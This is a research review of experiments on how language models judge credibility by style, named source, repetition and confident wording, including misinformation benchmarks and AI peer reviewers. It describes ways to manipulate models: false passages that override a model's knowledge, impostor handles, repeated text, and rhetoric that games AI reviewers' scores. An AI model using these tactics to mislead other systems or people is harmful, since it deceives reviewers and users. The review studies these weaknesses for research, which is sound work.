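Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, did vary style, on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, MisBench, contains about 10.3 million texts written by Llama 3 70B. The researchers took true statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and replaced part of each one to make it false. The model then wrote a passage supporting each false statement and rewrote it in six styles: a Wikipedia entry, a news report, a text with scientific references, a blog post, a technical text and a confidently worded text.

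For the style test, Peng and colleagues gave a model one false passage and a multiple-choice question, then measured how often it kept to the correct answer it had already learned instead of adopting the false one. Some questions involved a single fact, such as a person's employer. Others required the model to link two facts, such as who directed a film and where that director was born.

The Wikipedia and scientific styles misled models most on single-fact questions, while news reports and confident wording misled them most on multi-step questions. Peng and colleagues conclude that formal, objective text is riskier when a model only has to match a fact, and that narrative, subjective text is riskier when the model has to reason. One heading in their paper is worded the opposite way for multi-step questions, but the results under it and the summary that follows support this conclusion.

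The single-fact result fits the preference for formal text found in training. The multi-step result is harder to interpret. Narrative styles misled models most on those questions, but Peng and colleagues count news reports as narrative, whereas Li and colleagues treated newspaper prose as formal. Peng and colleagues also rescaled the results in their main chart to make the differences between styles easier to see, so the chart does not show how large those differences are.

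MisBench's style test gave models a false passage that contradicted their memory, whereas Wan and colleagues gave them two conflicting paragraphs, often with neither clearly right. In a related test with one false passage about a single fact, every model kept its correct answer less than 20 per cent of the time. When Peng and colleagues supplied a true passage as well, models generally favoured the true one, and larger models did so more strongly. A style that helps a false passage override a model's memory may help it much less when a true passage is also present.

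### Distrust or failure to read

MisBench's style results cannot show whether a model answers against a passage because it gives the passage little weight or because it did not find or understand the relevant claim. For either reason, a model could follow an encyclopedia entry more often than a blog post that makes its point only after three anecdotes. Even a clear effect of style would therefore not necessarily reflect trust.

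A simpler experiment shows how much rewording can matter when trust is hardly at issue. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages in simple language or in a formal academic tone. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or lost the exact words of the correct answer, then compared the answers a model gave from the original passage and from the rewrite, with no opposing passage.

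When Mistral-7B was given questions it could already answer unaided and passages that contained the answer, the academic rewrite changed 6.5 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 6.1 per cent from right to wrong. The figures for the simple rewrite were 7.7 and 7.3 per cent. Average accuracy therefore barely moved, although about one answer in eight changed with the academic version and one in seven with the simple one. Similarly, a style edit that had no average effect in Wan and colleagues' experiment may still have changed the outcome for many individual paragraphs.

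Yang and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which indicate how strongly the processing of one word draws on another. When a change to the passage caused a model to switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one, attention to the answer words in the passage fell slightly. This would be expected if the model had trouble locating the answer, but the evidence is weak. The analysis covered only 50 cases of each kind, and the difference between changed and unchanged answers was barely statistically significant. Attention might also fall when a model identifies a claim but discounts it.

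Models can extract answers from very poor prose. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models the same retrieved Wikipedia pages in 14 versions. Accuracy depended most on whether the text still contained the answer. Paraphrasing by Llama 3.3 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. Another program deleted about half the words, which left the text incoherent but preserved the answer in 98.5 per cent of cases. On that version, accuracy fell by two to four points for three of the models and rose by almost three for the fourth.

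In each trial, all five pages had received the same treatment, so none looked more carefully written than the rest. Ross and colleagues have shown that models can read mangled text, but not that they would follow it over a well-written page that contradicts it.

Poor spelling in users' questions also makes search results measurably worse. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions to be less formal, harder to read, more polite or less grammatical, and passed them to systems that search Wikipedia-style collections and other sources. On average, a measure of how often the top five results contained the answer fell by 18.5 per cent with typos, 19.6 per cent when the question was translated into Afrikaans and back, and 6.5 per cent when it was made more polite. The largest drop, 40.4 per cent, came from informal questions put to one search model on one dataset. The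 drop for another search model on the same questions was 15.6 per cent.

These are mostly failures to find the right documents. When Cao and colleagues translated and back-translated a question about the ship HMS Blankney, the name became "HMS Blankey". A search for the wrong name may well miss the page that has the answer. On one set of questions about people and works, rewording cut the performance of systems with search by 22.5 per cent on average, compared with 10.8 per cent for models answering from memory. These results don't show that models distrust people who spell badly, let alone badly spelt documents.

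Other tests of typos have the same limit. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) and *RARE* (2025) both test misspelt questions. *RARE* also rewords documents but does not misspell them. Yang and colleagues cite one earlier study of typos in documents, by Cho and colleagues, but its title describes an attack on the whole system. Such an attack searches for errors that do damage and does not test whether a model treats text with ordinary mistakes as credible.

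No published experiment appears to have tested whether models favour a correctly spelt passage over a misspelt one that contradicts it. Researchers could adapt Wan and colleagues' method by adding typos to one paragraph of each pair and checking that the model can still identify that paragraph's answer when shown it alone. If the model then favoured the misspelt paragraph less often, failure to understand the text would be a much less likely explanation.

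### Passages written by language models

Machine-written text is usually fluent and free of spelling mistakes, so language models that prefer it might be responding to its style. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) seemed to show such a preference. For each question, the experiment paired a Wikipedia passage with one that a language model had written to answer the question. The passages were of similar length, and only one of them led to the correct answer.

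GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered correctly 15 to 22 per cent of the time when only the Wikipedia passage was right, although they had all got these questions right when given that passage alone. They scored 71 to 95 per cent when only the machine-written passage was right. They also favoured passages by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

A model may favour the passage it generated because that passage repeats the answer the model would give from memory. To test this, the researchers selected questions on which the model's unaided answer differed from the answers in both passages. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 still gave the answer from its own passage 68 per cent of the time and the answer from the Wikipedia passage 13 per cent of the time, so agreement with memory was not the main cause of the preference.

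Two other differences between the passages had more to do with the models' preference for the machine-written ones. The machine-written passages were closer to the question in wording, and the models preferred them more strongly when this gap was wider. They were also complete, while the Wikipedia passages had been cut to a fixed length and could start or stop in the middle of a thought. The researchers then had the models write longer passages and cut those to the same length. On one dataset, among answers that matched one of the two passages, the share following the machine-written one fell from about 88 to 74 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 80 to 61 per cent for Llama 2 13B. On another, GPT-3.5's drop was much smaller. Ending the cut passages at a full stop made little difference, so broken sentences were not the main problem.

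If the style of machine-written text gave it an advantage, a machine paraphrase of a human passage should have one too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. In one comparison, where both passages were true or both were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own paraphrase over the human original 57 and 59 per cent of the time on two sets of questions. LLaMA-2-70B did so 52 and 41 per cent of the time. Position had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, which chose the first passage in over 70 per cent of these comparisons.

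The paraphrases were more predictable than the human passages. On one set of questions, the human passages had an average perplexity of 36.1, compared with 24.7 for GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 19.4 for LLaMA's, where a lower number means more predictable text. The models did not consistently prefer the more predictable text. But when Chen and colleagues had models write new passages from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose them 86 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 and 57 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B. These last figures come from only 100 passages. When two passages gave the same answer, the researchers also had to ask the model which one it had used, and its report may not have been accurate.

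Ross and colleagues' later experiment supports the same conclusion. Models did not favour machine-written versions of a page over other versions that preserved the answer equally well, nor did they favour text from their own model family. Much of the apparent preference for machine-written text in question answering therefore seems to come from passages being written to fit the question, which is also consistent with the effect of Wan and colleagues' prefix.

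The preference is more robust when a model acts as a judge. Both of Chen and colleagues' models gave machine-written versions of passages higher scores for general quality. When the models rated how suitable the passages were for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, but LLaMA-2-70B still did. Ross and colleagues also cite work by Laurito and colleagues in which models favoured machine-written texts over human-written ones. The effect of fluency may thus depend on whether the model has to assess a text or only take a fact from it.

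Fluency has more support as an explanation at the search stage, before the answering model sees any passage. Many search systems use a neural retriever, a model that scores how well each document matches a question. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that, across about 57.6 million question-document pairs, more predictable passages with more distinctive vocabulary tended to score higher. Machine-written passages have both features, and so do the passages labelled relevant in the retrievers' training data, so the retrievers may have learned the preference from that data.

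Different training can reverse a retriever's preference between human-written and machine-written text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), a retriever called Contriever strongly favoured human text after fine-tuning on human-written passages and machine text after fine-tuning on machine-written versions of them. Even search methods that only match words can favour machine-written documents if a language model has rephrased the question, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). An AI search tool that rewrites its user's question before searching may therefore find more machine-written pages, even if the model that reads them has no preference for their style.

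## Experiments that hold style fixed and change the named source

Newspaper prose usually appears under a newspaper's name, and forum prose under a username. A model that judges a news report more credible than a forum post may therefore be responding only to the name. Measuring the effect of the prose requires knowing how much the name alone affects the judgment. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested this by changing the name and keeping the text the same.

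### Invented sources in plain tables

Schuster and colleagues gave models two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables left almost no room for style and differed in a single value, such as a date of birth or a budget. The models answered a multiple-choice question about that value. The researchers made 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders to 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

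The sources were invented too, so that no model could have prior associations with them. Newspapers and government agencies were named after fictional places, as in "The Harwick Herald" and "Civil Registry of Harwick". Individuals had common American names, and social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

A model may lean towards one value before it sees any source. Schuster and colleagues therefore measured how far its answer moved once the sources appeared:

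> SP = P(A | table A from source x, table B from source y) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the model's probability for answer A, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a model gives 3 March a probability of 52 per cent when neither table has a source, and 60 per cent when the Harwick Gazette supports 3 March and a forum user supports 5 May. The source preference is then 8 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs.

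Every model preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, the models overall ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The ranking also held for 11 models when they could answer that the question was unanswerable, which most of them rarely did.

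The size of the preference depends heavily on the comparison. At least for Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, whether a source was named mattered far more than which source it was. A government source gained 29.6 points against no source but only 3.4 against a social media user.

All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender made little difference. In a comparison that came close to testing style, the models showed no consistent preference between handles built from an ordinary name, such as @Joshua_Reyes, and handles built from random words. People tend to trust handles with ordinary names more.

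Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference had the same direction as the preference in their behaviour but was significantly stronger. In another 38, a significant preference reversed when the models were asked directly. A study that only asks models for credibility ratings would therefore often exaggerate the effect of a source and sometimes get its direction wrong.

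### Repetition can outweigh the source

The researchers then compared a government agency with social media users in three ways. In the first, two users each supplied a copy of the same table. All the models now favoured the users' version, and the average preference shifted by 33.9 points. In the second, the same two users were named above a single table, and the models still favoured the government's version, with a shift of only 6.2 points. In the third, one user's table appeared twice. This added no new source, but the preference shifted by 30.0 points and every model favoured the repeated table.

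The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to how many people it came from. Telling them to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better, though Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one model.

In these experiments, models had to choose between equally plausible values without step-by-step reasoning. A model that can reason before answering might notice that the two tables are copies. The results still suggest that experiments on style should show each version of a claim equally often, because repetition could easily hide the effect of the wording.

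### Real names on equivalent stories

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but different publishers. The publishers were real, so they had reputations that invented ones lack. For news, the model had to choose the story with higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally had stronger preferences among publishers, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on how to rank them.

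Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when its name was on health and medical papers, but 19 per cent when it was on computer vision papers. A general preference for famous journals would not produce such a gap. Others were odd. For computational linguistics papers, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a machine translation conference.

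Models can also fail to recognise a source they otherwise favour. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time when shown its full name, but 53 per cent when shown the handle @apfactcheck and 51 per cent when shown the account's X address. The organisation's own web address did not cause this drop. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such gaps. A fake account whose handle spells out a trusted name might be chosen more often than the genuine account with an abbreviated one.

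The wording of a credential mattered too. Models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age in years or its founding year, even when both implied the same age. This is technically an effect of style, although the study was about sources.

For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. These articles differed in style and content as well as source, so the researchers compared the models' choices with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped. Swapping the names changed the choices noticeably, and models readily selected right-leaning articles under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The models' apparent political preference for certain articles is therefore partly a preference for certain outlets.

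Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. But prompting worked well in a shopping task, where GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4 per cent of the time when free to choose and 70 per cent of the time when told to prioritise price. It may be easier to prompt a model to give weight to a factor than to disregard one.

In all of these tasks, the models judged quality, and an outlet's name is reasonable evidence of quality. Unlike Schuster and colleagues, Khan and colleagues did not test which of two contradictory facts a model would believe.

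### Mastheads, dates and page design

Models that read images may see a source's logo and page layout as well as its name. Liao and Cao put the same article under the mastheads of eight outlets and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether it came from a credible news source. Under the *New York Times* masthead, the odds that the model would answer yes were about 550 to 1 in favor. Under the masthead of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, they were about 100 to 1 against. The model's ranking of the outlets closely matched professional ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88, although it overrated the *Daily Mail*.

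The question was about the source, so the masthead was likely to make some difference. Comparing the versions with good and dubious sourcing is a better test. A respected masthead still led to a favourable verdict on an article full of warning signs, and the masthead had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. Across seven models, an outlet's name or web domain could override the content in this way, but a named author or the page layout could not. Articles in a broadsheet design still came across as more credible than articles in a tabloid design.

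An earlier study, *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), found that source names hardly mattered. It used Wan and colleagues' contested questions and added 125 about things that do not exist, such as a project to edit the genes of leopards. Each model read one document supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". Chiang and Lee then swapped the documents' publication dates, sources or page designs and left the text unchanged. The figures below are for the 125 added questions.

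The date had a large effect. When GPT-4 Turbo knew the current date, it answered "no" 92.8 per cent of the time if the "no" document was dated 2024 and the other 2020, and 20.0 per cent of the time if the dates were swapped. Whether a document was labelled as coming from Wikipedia or the blogging platform WordPress had almost no effect. GPT-4 Turbo answered "no" 80.0 per cent of the time when the "no" document was labelled Wikipedia and the "yes" document WordPress, and 78.4 per cent when the labels were swapped. When asked, the models still rated Wikipedia as the more trustworthy site.

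Chiang and Lee's results may differ from those of Schuster and colleagues partly because Chiang and Lee counted changed answers, whereas Schuster and colleagues recorded shifts in probability, which can be real but too small to change an answer. Some models also left little room for an effect. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, answered "no" in at least 97 per cent of these trials when it had to reply in one word, whichever site supported "no". Chiang and Lee's documents also argued for their answers in full paragraphs, which may have mattered more than one line about where they came from. All the models they tested are now several generations old, so newer models might behave differently.

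Page design had a strong effect on the Claude 3 models when they saw only screenshots. Haiku answered "no" 79.2 per cent of the time when the "no" page was professionally formatted and the "yes" page was plain, but 10.4 per cent when the designs were swapped. GPT-4o showed no such preference. When the models received the text as well as the screenshots, the effect mostly disappeared, though some remained for Haiku.

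This may have little to do with trust, since the plain page may just have been harder for the model to read. Chiang and Lee read Haiku's explanations from trials in which the plain page supported "yes" and the formatted page supported "no". Haiku sometimes misread the plain page as supporting "no", attributed content from the formatted page to it, or altered one of its sentences to support "no". They found no explanation that mentioned the formatting.

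### Experts, percentages and calculators

An unnamed source can still persuade a model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) had four models answer 5,000 difficult multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated the questions with an added sentence attributing one wrong answer to somebody. They counted how often models switched from the correct answer to that wrong one.

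When the sentence was "A subject expert chose option X", the models switched in 41.1 per cent of cases. When it attributed the same option to most people who had seen the question, they switched in 12.5 per cent. In other prompts, the source was "correct N% of the time", with N set to 20, 50 or 90:

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
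| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

*Percentage of initially correct answers that changed to the wrong answer named in the prompt.*

Gemma's behaviour depended almost entirely on the source's stated reliability, while GPT-5.4 barely reacted to it. The source was always wrong, which makes GPT-5.4 look better, but the models had no way of knowing that. Gemma answered only 59.4 per cent of the questions correctly without help, so it had good reason to listen to a source that was supposedly right 90 per cent of the time. Qwen's behaviour is the hardest to defend, since it followed a source described as usually wrong about as often as one described as usually right.

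The smaller figures are uncertain because Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. Some of GPT-5.4's changes may be ordinary instability. They also required one-letter answers and turned off extended reasoning where they could. The models might defer less if they could work through the question again.

The English prompt said that a fourth source, a student, "guessed" the answer, while the expert and the majority "chose" it, so the wording changed along with the source. If a model follows the expert more often than the student, either change could be the cause.

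Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture of source and wording in arithmetic. In one problem, a user might wrongly offer 137 as the answer to 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. All nine models in this test accepted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is". The median difference in acceptance rate was 17.6 percentage points.

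The two phrases differ in confidence as well as in source, because "I believe" expresses some doubt. A third version kept the calculator but added that the user was not fully sure they had typed the problem correctly. In eight of the nine models, the acceptance rate for this version was between the other two. So the certainty of a report seems to matter even when its named source stays the same, although a possible typing mistake is also a real reason for doubt.

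The models had only the user's word that there was a calculator. Kawada and Kellis call this claimed provenance, and they prove that a model cannot reliably identify a message's origin from text that an impostor could write equally well. The model would need a check outside the text, such as a cryptographic signature. The same argument applies to style, since anyone who can write a message can also choose its tone.

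Kawada and Kellis also compared answers from a user with answers presented as a software tool's output. Models accepted more wrong answers from the tool, but in six of eight models the tool's advantage was smaller when the wrong answer was already plausible to the model. Sources may therefore matter most when a model does not already lean toward an answer. If so, experiments on invented people and places, including Schuster and colleagues', could overstate how much a source matters on familiar topics.

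### Studies in which style and name change together

Suppose a language model chooses a closure date for the Harwick footbridge in 70 per cent of comparisons when the date appears in newspaper prose under the Gazette's name, and in 50 per cent when it appears in forum prose under a username. The difference could come from the prose, the name or both. To find out, an experimenter would also have to test newspaper prose under the username and forum prose under the Gazette's name. If the model chose the date in 52 and 68 per cent of these comparisons respectively, the name would account for 18 of the 20 points and the prose for two.

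*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) compares sources by authority and, separately, by document type in tests of deep-research agents, which search for sources and write reports from them. Across six combinations of agent software and model, the agents adopted false conclusions from high-authority sources 61.0 per cent of the time and from low-authority sources 46.2 per cent of the time. The gap between document types was larger, with rates of 61.0 per cent for material presented as a research paper and 37.5 per cent for material presented as a post. Blogs and news articles fell in between.

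We can't yet conclude that style matters more than the source, because the size of each gap depends on how different the chosen extremes were. A low-authority institution may be closer to a high-authority one than a post is to a paper. A paper also differs from a post in more than style, since its format implies that researchers wrote it and it may include methods and references that look like evidence.

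*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a design that separates more of these factors. Four sources in a group conversation give a model numerical estimates, and only one source's message changes in presentation. The experiment varies that presentation independently of the source's framing as an authority and the number of other sources that agree with it. It then uses the model's own estimate to measure how far the model moved towards that source.

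Removing the labels is a simpler solution, but the model may still be influenced by the source it infers from the style. The models Schuster and colleagues tested had never encountered the invented newspapers, so they must have responded to the kind of source the names suggested. Newspaper prose could suggest the same kind of source without a name. If style works this way, its effect should shrink when the text is clearly labeled, which researchers could check by running the same rewrites with and without a label. Until they do, if a model trusts a false claim more in a hospital note than on a forum, the reason could be the clinical wording, the authority of the doctor who supposedly wrote the note, or both.

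## Experiments on scientific papers rewritten to sound more or less confident

Anonymous peer review removes the influence of authors' names, because reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper. Language models' judgments also matter in practice here, since many reviewers now use these models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, were almost entirely AI-generated, although the conference forbade this. Those reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for reviews by people.

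### Four versions of each paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues drew their 504 papers from submissions to this conference, choosing 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 research areas. They removed the figures, appendices and authors' names. Claude Opus 5 then rewrote each paper in four ways, one section at a time.

The confident version used fewer hedges (such as "may") and more boosters (such as "clearly") than the original, and the hesitant version did the reverse. The "native" version used a wider range of academic vocabulary, set phrases and sentence structures than the "non-native" version. No version contained deliberate typos or grammatical errors, so the experiment compares styles of competent writing and cannot show how models treat badly written papers.

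Another rewritten passage from the researchers' own paper also shifts slightly in meaning. In the original, a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's scientific content. In the confident version it "preserves" the content, and in the hesitant version it "should, as far as possible, preserve" it. The original states a requirement, but the confident version can be read as a report that the rewrite meets it. Two sentences later, the hesitant version changes "evaluate" to "attempt to assess", which leaves some doubt about whether the researchers succeeded. Scientists normally hedge their interpretations, but it is odder for them to hedge a description of what they did.

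### What the six reviewers preferred

Six models reviewed the papers. Each received one version at a time, wrote a full review and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher (%) | Hesitant version scored higher (%) | Ratio | Accepted only the confident version (%) | Accepted only the hesitant version (%) |
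|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 9 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

*Percentages of all 504 papers. In the remaining papers the two versions tied.*

All six models significantly favoured the confident versions, though in 85 per cent of pairs the two ratings differed by no more than one point. Shifts this small can still change the verdict on papers near the acceptance threshold. Gemma and Qwen hardly ever changed their verdict because their average ratings were so high that they accepted almost everything.

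Models can rate the same text differently on different occasions, so a changed verdict is not in itself a sign of bias. When Gemini reviewed identical papers ten times, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The native and non-native versions show roughly how many verdicts change without any consistent preference. For 7.5 per cent of papers, Claude accepted only the native version, and for 8.5 per cent it accepted only the non-native version. The gap between 21.0 and 2.8 per cent is therefore better evidence of bias than the 21.0 per cent alone.

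None of the six models significantly preferred native or non-native English overall, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.3. Four rated the native versions as clearer but did not give them higher overall ratings, which is arguably how a good reviewer should behave. Confident wording, however, raised all six models' ratings for soundness, significance and evidence.

The null result for native English could mean that the rewrites were too similar for the models to notice. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style when reviewing 126 papers. GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and the ratio was 4.3 for Claude, so both models could detect the difference. Qwen and GLM showed no significant preference even then, which makes their null results less informative.

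The researchers also combined the two kinds of rewriting. When Claude compared papers that sounded confident but non-native with papers that sounded hesitant but native, it rated the confident paper higher in 24 per cent of cases and the hesitant one higher in 4 per cent.

### A reward for confidence or a penalty for hedging

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that model reviewers systematically reward confident rhetoric. However, the hesitant rewrites differed from the originals more than the confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, while the hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. The hesitant versions also had the lowest score for factual consistency. The models may have been reacting to an unusual amount of hedging, or to small losses of content, more than to confidence.

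The researchers reply mainly by comparing the results with those for the unmodified papers. The table below adds the average scores of the native and non-native versions, which Claude Opus 5 had also rewritten, but without instructions to make them sound more or less confident.

| Reviewer | Unmodified | Native / non-native | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
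| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models rated the hesitant versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above the originals, while Claude and Gemini rated the confident versions significantly below. Gemini's ratings dropped more from the original to the confident version than from the confident to the hesitant one, so rewriting itself seems to have lowered its ratings more than hesitancy did. This may be because the rewriting instructions removed all references to appendices. If the unmodified papers kept theirs, they would have seemed better supported by evidence.

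The native and non-native versions are a fairer baseline because they went through the same process. Every model scored the confident versions about the same as these and the hesitant versions lower, so most of the effect in this comparison is a penalty for hedging. GPT-5.5 may be an exception, because confidence raised the scores it gave by the same small amount that hesitancy lowered them.

The researchers then changed hedges and boosters separately, using word lists and simple rules, and had three of the models review all 504 papers again:

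- **Adding hedges to the confident version.** Hedges rose from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words, and all three models gave significantly lower ratings. Claude rated the version with added hedges higher for 6 per cent of papers and lower for 39 per cent.
- **Removing boosters from the confident version.** Boosters fell from 3.2 to 1.4 per 1,000 words. Only Claude gave significantly lower ratings.
- **Adding boosters to the hesitant version.** Boosters rose from 0.8 to 2.9 per 1,000 words, but all three models gave lower ratings, not higher ones.

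These results also suggest that hedges matter more than boosters. But no mechanically edited version did better than the version it came from. A program that inserts words by rule can produce clumsy sentences, and a text that is both "clearly" and "possibly" true may seem confused. A control that inserted neutral words in the same way would show how much of the loss comes from clumsiness. Testing smaller additions would also help, since even 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words is more than four times the rate in the original papers. The native versions had 2.3, and no model rated them significantly lower than the non-native versions, which had 1.5.

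Other checks support the basic finding. Claude still favoured confident papers when the researchers shortened the review instructions. All six models favoured the confident versions of both accepted and rejected papers, although Gemini's preference was not significant for rejected papers. The penalty for heavy hedging therefore seems real and would matter to a very cautious writer. There is much less evidence that an ordinary paper would gain from sounding bolder. Whether models are wrong to penalise hedges depends partly on whether a hedge is part of a claim's content.

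### Emphasis, novelty and vocabulary

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tests more kinds of wording separately. The experiment used 120 ICLR submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in two opposite directions along each of six dimensions, and five models reviewed the rewrites. The table shows the average change in overall score from the original.

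| What the rewrite changed | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.289 | −0.303 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.136 | −0.289 |
| Prominence of the paper's contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.142 | +0.034 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.017 | +0.006 |

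Cautious claims again lowered ratings more than assertive ones raised them, this time with different rewriting models. Complex vocabulary made almost no difference, which fits the null result for native English. By contrast, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined unaltered articles and found that, in many fields, linguistic complexity was more closely associated with ChatGPT's ratings than with experts'. However, articles with complex language may differ from others in content.

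In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, rewriting papers to make their contributions less prominent or their technical language plainer slightly raised the average score. A strong model may therefore improve a paper a little whatever the rewriting instruction, so the difference in score between papers rewritten in opposite directions measures the effect of style better than either change alone. That difference was 0.59 points for emphasis on results and 0.01 for complexity.

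The rewriting models had more freedom here than in the experiment on confidence. They could reorganise tables, captions and the discussion of results, and they did not have to preserve the exact meaning of each sentence. A paper that points out a comparison readers would otherwise have to find themselves arguably presents its evidence better. Part of the largest effect may therefore be a reasonable response to clearer presentation.

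A stricter review prompt lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the models more or less sensitive to wording. Sensitivity depended more on which model did the reviewing. Averaged over all six dimensions, the "less" versions lowered Claude Sonnet 5's scores by 0.29 to 0.37 points, depending on the rewriting model and prompt, and left GPT-5.5's scores almost unchanged.

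### Human reviewers

Human reviewers may also be biased by language, but the best-known experiment on this is weak. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four short abstracts about speech and language. Some abstracts were in standard academic English. For the others, native Chinese speakers translated the text into Chinese and back into English, and the researchers edited the result to be comprehensible but clearly non-standard. In one abstract, "bilingual children" became "bilingual child".

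The abstracts in non-standard English received lower ratings, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Only 53 people rated any abstracts, and 37 rated all four. When the researchers left out those who had not finished, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.184). Because of a survey error, two of the four abstracts never appeared in non-standard English. Only one of the other two clearly did worse in non-standard English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results statistically inconclusive.

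The standard and non-standard versions also differed slightly in content. The standard version of one abstract describes the comparison group as "age-matched controls", while the non-standard version uses the less precise description of children of the same age range. Only the non-standard version names the software used to measure the recordings. The researchers did not test whether readers understood both versions equally well.

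The human reviewers in these studies read abstracts with obvious grammatical errors, while the models read whole papers without any, so the results don't show that only people are biased against non-native English. A fair comparison would give both groups the same texts.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared models' ratings of the unmodified papers with those of human reviewers. Claude's ratings agreed more closely with the average human rating (0.882 out of 1) than one human reviewer's ratings typically did with the others' (0.835). Claude also had the strongest preference for confident papers. A model can therefore agree with people on ordinary papers and still be biased towards confident wording. Human reviewers might share this bias, but this is unknown because none of them rated the rewrites.

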